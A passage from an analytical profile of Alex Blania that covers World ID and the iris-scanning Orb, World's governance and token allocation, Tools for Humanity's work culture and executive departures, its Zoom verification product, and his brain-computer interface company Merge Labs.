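Figures for accounts are much lower. Fowler (2026), in *You’ve Been Arguing With an Internet Bot*, cites Meta's estimate that about 4% of its more than three billion monthly users are fake, which would be at least 120 million accounts. TikTok blocked more than 700 million fake accounts in the first half of 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many remained. Not every fake account is a bot. When X began showing where accounts operate from, "Maga Nadine", an account with 390,000 followers, turned out to be in Morocco. If a person runs that account, they could get a World ID like anyone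 else.

Nobody seems to publish a reliable figure for AI's share of all online content, so the 90% forecast may be impossible to check even after its target date.

### From basic income to bots

In 2023 Blania still described sharing AI's wealth as a founding purpose of the company. He told the OpenAI audience that UBI was a big part of why Altman had started it. He said World would provide a way to pay out money that came from elsewhere. A company like OpenAI, for example, could decide to share a percentage of its revenue with every user. He expected websites to want proof of personhood within about two years, with global governance of AI and UBI experiments coming later.

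As of May 2025, Blania had recently "made the decision to stop talking" about UBI at the company. He told TIME that UBI was one potential answer and that giving people access to the latest AI models was another. He did not say he had changed his mind about UBI. He probably stopped talking about it partly because he knew the subject put people off. In 2023 he had observed that it made people outside AI circles think of political redistribution.

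Ben Horowitz, the investor who joined Blania on the a16z podcast, remembered the original pitch as being about bots. But he also remembered seeing an Orb before the pandemic, when the team had not yet built one. Unless he saw a mock-up, his memory of the pitch is weaker evidence than the 2021 press coverage, in which the founders talked about money.

Blania said that some people at OpenAI had warned him that the public would hate him for denying personhood to AIs, so the company changed its term "proof of personhood" to "proof of human".

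### Wider AI risk

Of AI's dangers, Blania mostly discusses deception and persuasion. In 2023 he said that the company did not see AI as a problem and that Twitter's bots did not outweigh its benefits. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he thinks advanced AI could escape human control or whether laboratories should slow down.

In May 2025, according to TBPN Digest, Blania thought that a superintelligence able to fool the Orb with a fake iris was at least ten years away. He also argued that defences would improve along with the attacks, and that the side with more computing power would be stronger. Nine months later he told Sourcery, "We're probably in the last innings before superintelligence." He may have meant a less powerful system the second time, but if he meant the same kind, the Orb could become obsolete much sooner than he had assumed.

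### Objections and replies

Elizabeth Renieris, a lawyer and technology researcher, has objected that one of Altman's companies is selling a solution to a problem that another helps to cause. Birchall (2026) makes the same point in *How to save the internet*, citing a new OpenAI image generator that is far more convincing than early models. OpenClaw is an even better example, because Blania said that many platforms started contacting him after its arrival (the podcast transcript garbles what appears to be its earlier name, Clawdbot), and OpenAI hired its creator. Blania, who told TIME "I'm really excited to make a lot of money," has a financial interest too, since the project sets aside 25% of its tokens for investors and staff.

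Altman accepted that one could call convincing fake humans a downside of AI, but said he would not naturally put it that way. The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't show that the problem is invented or that the Orb fails to solve it. Other developers would keep making convincing bots if OpenAI stopped tomorrow. The conflict would matter most if OpenAI had to choose a proof of personhood for its own services, which Blania listed in 2023 as a possible area of partnership.

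Another fear is that if websites came to require a World ID, the network's owners could gain great influence over who takes part in online life. Altman replied that the network's users would own and govern it, though the company's 2023 white paper called community governance "perhaps the most formidable challenge of the entire project". Under its plan, Tools for Humanity could charge platforms fees, while competitors could build their own apps and Orbs.

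In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Nick Pickles, the chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity, discussed whether people would have to prove their identities online and give up their privacy (Bateman and Pickles, 2026). Blania's answer is that World ID users stay anonymous. This answers the privacy concern well, but it doesn't help someone who refuses to have their eyes photographed. Blania told Sourcery that "every human on these platforms" would need some version of the proof, which would leave such a person with little choice.

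Divya Siddarth, founder of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, told TIME that a centralised system would be a security nightmare and allow a lot of surveillance, and that World ID had "some issues". But she also thought the internet could not stay as it was and that "something in this direction is necessary". Her view supports the first half of Blania's argument more than the second, because a rival system could meet the same need.

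## Blania's position in 2026

In December 2026, Blania is chief executive of Tools for Humanity and a co-founder of World and of Merge Labs, a research company that aims to connect brains to computers. Torpey described him as chief executive on 20 October 2026, and no report since then suggests that he has left. Chief executive is the only one of these roles that is clearly a job, because co-founding World gives him no formal authority over the network and no public source lists him in an operating role at Merge Labs.

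As chief executive, Blania sets the company's strategy and is responsible for developing its technology, according to his Blockworks speaker biography. Zonebourse's *Alexander Blania*, an older market-data entry, also lists him as a director. According to its website, Tools for Humanity has more than 500 staff and headquarters in San Francisco and Munich, and Altman is its chairman. Normally a chairman leads the board, which can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business day to day. News stories often call the company "Altman-led", which is misleading about who manages it.

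### Who controls what

Formally, Blania runs a supplier to the World project. When the project changed its name in 2024, Tools for Humanity stopped calling itself the parent company and asked to be credited as a "contributor", according to Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership*. The company develops software, makes hardware and helps with logistics. It also owns and operates World App, which nearly all users depend on. Torpey was still describing the company as World's parent in 2026.

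The World Foundation has no owners or shareholders. Its website names three of its four directors (Chris Waclawek, Phillip Sippl and Pascal Weinberger, who acts through his own firm) and describes the fourth only as a professional director based in the Cayman Islands. The foundation controls World Assets, a British Virgin Islands company that distributes the WLD tokens. Blania is not on the foundation's board, so he has no formal vote on how it spends its money or distributes its tokens.

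In practice, the foundation and Tools for Humanity have been close. Fortune (2023) found that two of the foundation's three directors at the time had been early employees of the company, and that the foundation did not name the third online. It isn't clear who chose the current four directors.

Blania's company also still makes the Orbs. World has published hardware and software components so that outsiders can build their own, but Pleasure to Burn, in *Do you trust Sam Altman's "orb" to assign you a biometric digital ID?*, looked for an outside maker and found none. A link that should have led to the privacy policies of other "companies building orbs" went back to the page it was on. The newsletter is hostile to digital IDs in general, but on this point it relies on World's own pages, which acknowledge that the project depends on Tools for Humanity for manufacturing and distribution. (Jabil,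 which assembled Orbs in 2023, did so as a contractor.)

The promised handover to users has not gone far. The foundation's founding documents allow for a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote through software on a blockchain. The DAO could send recommendations to the board, which would have to do its best to carry them out unless the law or the directors' duties to the foundation prevented it. This would transfer real power, but the documents only make it possible, and for now the four directors govern. World's white paper describes decentralisation in stages, the last of which needs further changes to the network's technology, operations and governance.

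The company transferred the protocol to a foundation in 2023, and the foundation has not yet passed it on. According to the newsletter Pleasure to Burn, Bavaria's regulator found that the outside organisations that help to store iris data all used Amazon's cloud service, which makes them less independent of each other than the design assumes. World has since changed its method, but the new one also uses Amazon, according to the newsletter.

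### Who gets the tokens

World Assets can issue at most 10 billion WLD in the 15 years after launch. After that, according to TokenRadar, the network's governance could vote to add up to 1.5% a year. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) shows how the original supply was divided.

| Recipient | Share | WLD |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 75% | 7.5 billion |
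| Investors in Tools for Humanity | 13.5% | 1.35 billion |
| Initial development team | 9.8% | 980 million |
| Reserve | 1.7% | 170 million |

The last three rows make up the insiders' 25%. The project had earlier promised to limit insiders to 20%. It said it raised their share because the network had been more "complex and costly" to build than expected and because markets were difficult. The change moved 500 million tokens from the community to insiders.

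Blania presumably holds part of the development team's 9.8%, but no public source gives his share. The whole team's allocation would be worth about $270 million at 27 cents a token, the average price World Assets got in a private sale in March 2026. That is only a rough guide, because selling that many tokens at once would push the price down. WLD has fallen about 95% from its peak.

At launch, the foundation aimed to give users 6 billion tokens over 15 years, which leaves 1.5 billion of the community's 75% allocation for other purposes. These seem to include paying Blania's company. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* reports that the foundation transferred 93.7 million WLD to Tools for Humanity for reaching milestones in 2025, the first time it had paid the company in tokens. The milestones included a new Orb design,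 launches in several countries and 11 million verified people using the network each month.

That payment would be worth about $25 million at the March 2026 price. The foundation was paying for engineering work, which it has to buy from outside because it has few staff. But this means the company Blania runs can receive tokens beyond the insiders' 25%, from a foundation that the company's former employees helped to govern.

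### "Nothing else should matter"

In January 2025 Blania told a staff meeting that he thought about the company's success every day and that they should too. "Nothing else should matter," he said, and anyone who wanted something else "should just not be here". Business Insider reviewed a recording, and Quiroz-Gutierrez covered the remarks for Fortune that November in *Sam Altman’s eye-scanning orb startup says employees should only care about work* (2025). Blania also described politics and diversity programmes as distractions from the mission.

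Slides at the company's former San Francisco office contained similar demands. Staff were to work weekends and always be on call, because the project was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and its success was important for humanity. The company had no time for "slowness and comfort", and staff weren't to worry about hurting each other's feelings.

The company did not dispute any of this. Tiago Sada, its chief product officer, wrote on X that the allegations were "absolutely correct" and advertised the company's job openings. A spokesperson told Fortune that being open about its values had helped the company build a passionate team.

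That answer is reasonable for new recruits, who can read the coverage and apply elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the approach works. Some of the project's worst problems, such as the careless sign-ups in its field tests and the unlawful data collection in Kenya, arguably came from moving too fast, and a culture that treats slowness as a fault could make such mistakes more likely.

Less than three months after the Fortune article, Business Insider reported that several of Blania's senior colleagues had left. Crypto Briefing relayed the story in *Worldcoin’s parent company faces leadership shakeup as identity verification plans advance*, and Miller (2026) covered it on 10 February in *Leadership Changes at Tools for Humanity and Their Implications*. Adrian Ludwig, the chief architect and security officer, and Damien Kieran, the legal and privacy chief, left first, followed by the heads of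 protocol, people, talent and device product. Blania appointed interim executives to important positions, according to internal Slack messages seen by Business Insider.

Former employees said the company's culture and leadership had contributed to the departures. The company replied that it respected the people who had left and remained focused on its mission, which does not answer the complaint. The published summaries don't give the number of former employees who complained or their exact objections, and executives leave startups for many reasons. Still, these departures were awkward for the company because Kieran had been explaining to the press why it should not have to delete the data derived from people's irises, and Ludwig was responsible for keeping that data safe. No public source seems to show whether Blania has since filled the posts permanently.

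Layoffs followed in June 2026. In an email, the human resources team said the company was changing some roles and teams as part of a shift in its strategy and operating priorities, according to TechSpot, again citing Business Insider. TechSpot attributed the cuts to regulatory trouble and difficulty making a profit, which may well be right, though the email, as reported, mentions neither.

The company did not disclose how many people lost their jobs. The press reported at the time that it had more than 500 employees, and its website still gave that figure in September. The cuts may have been small, the company may have hired again, or the page may have been out of date.

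### Selling to businesses

The investment tracker PitchBook has valued Tools for Humanity at about $2.5 billion, but TechSpot reported that the company had struggled to show how the Orb could earn money sustainably. In 2026 Blania's company has been trying to earn money from businesses that need to know whether they are dealing with a person. World announced deals with the dating app Tinder and the video-call service Zoom in April, and by June it also had one with the electronic-signature company Docusign.

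The most developed of these products is World ID for Zoom, which became available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October 2026. Blania presented it at Money20/20, a financial technology conference, as part of a set of tools for banks and other financial firms. World's usual example of video-call fraud is a 2024 case at the engineering firm Arup, in which an employee transferred $25.6 million after a call where every other participant was a deepfake.

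Torpey explains that the Orb leaves a signed copy of its photograph of the user's face on their phone. Before a call, the user takes a live selfie in the app, and the system compares the photograph, the selfie and frames from the Zoom video. If all three match, everyone on the call can see a badge next to the user's image. A check lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend that to 30 days.

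The longer setting looks like a weakness. The badge belongs to a Zoom account, so if nothing repeats the comparison, a badge from three weeks ago shows only that the right person was using the account then. A thief who took over the account yesterday might still have the badge. An employer trying to prevent a fraud like the one at Arup would do better to ask for a new check before any large payment.

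Companies that sign up can have an Orb in their office so that employees can enrol at work. This solves a practical problem for World, which has far fewer Orbs than it once planned. It also complicates consent, because an employer is harder to refuse than a stranger in a shopping centre.

Jeff John Roberts reported in the Fortune newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) that several big financial companies were adopting World's technology. The Block, which Torpey cites, more cautiously said that the partners were exploring the technology and noted that World had named no bank as a customer. No bank appears to have signed up publicly since.

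World named five initial partners for the Zoom product: Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. At least two of them have a financial interest in the project's success. Bain Capital's crypto arm took part in a $135 million sale of WLD in May 2025 and bought more in July 2026, in a $52.5 million sale led by Pantera. Torpey reports no WLD purchases by the other three. These investments make the list weaker evidence of demand than five unconnected firms would be, although there is nothing improper about investors trying a product they have funded, and startups often find their first customers that way.

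So far, the token sales are much more visible than any income from customers. Miller (2026), in *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions*, reports that World Assets sold about 239 million WLD to four buyers in March for about $65 million. The July sale brings the 2026 total to at least $117.5 million. Raising money this way gets harder as the price falls. At 5% of the token's peak price, the project has to sell twenty times as many tokens to raise the same amount, and it can sell each token only once.

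### Merge Labs

Blania's second company, Merge Labs, came out of secrecy on 15 January 2026. It plans to build a brain-computer interface, a device that lets people control computers with their thoughts and might eventually send information from computers to the brain. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) says a source told TechCrunch the figure was $250 million. The investors include OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve.

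Elon Musk's Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, uses a robot to place electrodes in the brain. Electrodes pick up clear signals, but only from the neurons near them, and they can damage the surrounding tissue. Merge Labs is starting with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain and pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across. To get a stronger signal, it wants to give neurons proteins that would make their activity detectable with ultrasound.

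The aim is to avoid putting hardware into brain tissue, though this could still involve an implant. Core Memory expects that an early device might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain. Since the dura lies under the skull, the first users would probably still need surgery. An external device may come later.

The proteins may be the harder part. Merge Labs hasn't said how it would get them into the brain, and Core Memory assumes it would use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The company plans to begin with medical trials and hopes to reach the general public eventually. Blania said there was "still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years.

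Merge Labs' scientific founders are Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who had worked on ultrasound interfaces at the non-profit Forest Neurotech. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Blania, Altman and Sandro Herbig, who also worked at Tools for Humanity, as the technology entrepreneurs who complement them. Blania told Core Memory that the three of them had talked to "every kind of scientist you can imagine" and concluded that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted.

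Blania's current role at Merge Labs is unclear. He and the other founders, except Altman, showed Core Memory their plans, so he seems to be more than a founder in name. Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell* says that Altman is unlikely to take part in daily management, but it doesn't say whether Blania will, and it lists no title for him beyond co-founder.

Crypto Briefing suggested that the new venture raised questions about how much leadership Tools for Humanity would get. The question is fair, because Blania had told his staff a year earlier that nothing else should matter. He said he had become convinced that a device of this kind was as important as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and that he "personally got obsessed with it". If he only helped to found the company and raise its money, the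 distraction may have been brief. There is no public information on how he divides his time.

OpenAI's investment in a business that Blania co-founded also adds to the conflict of interest that critics already see in Altman's two roles, because it ties Blania to OpenAI too.
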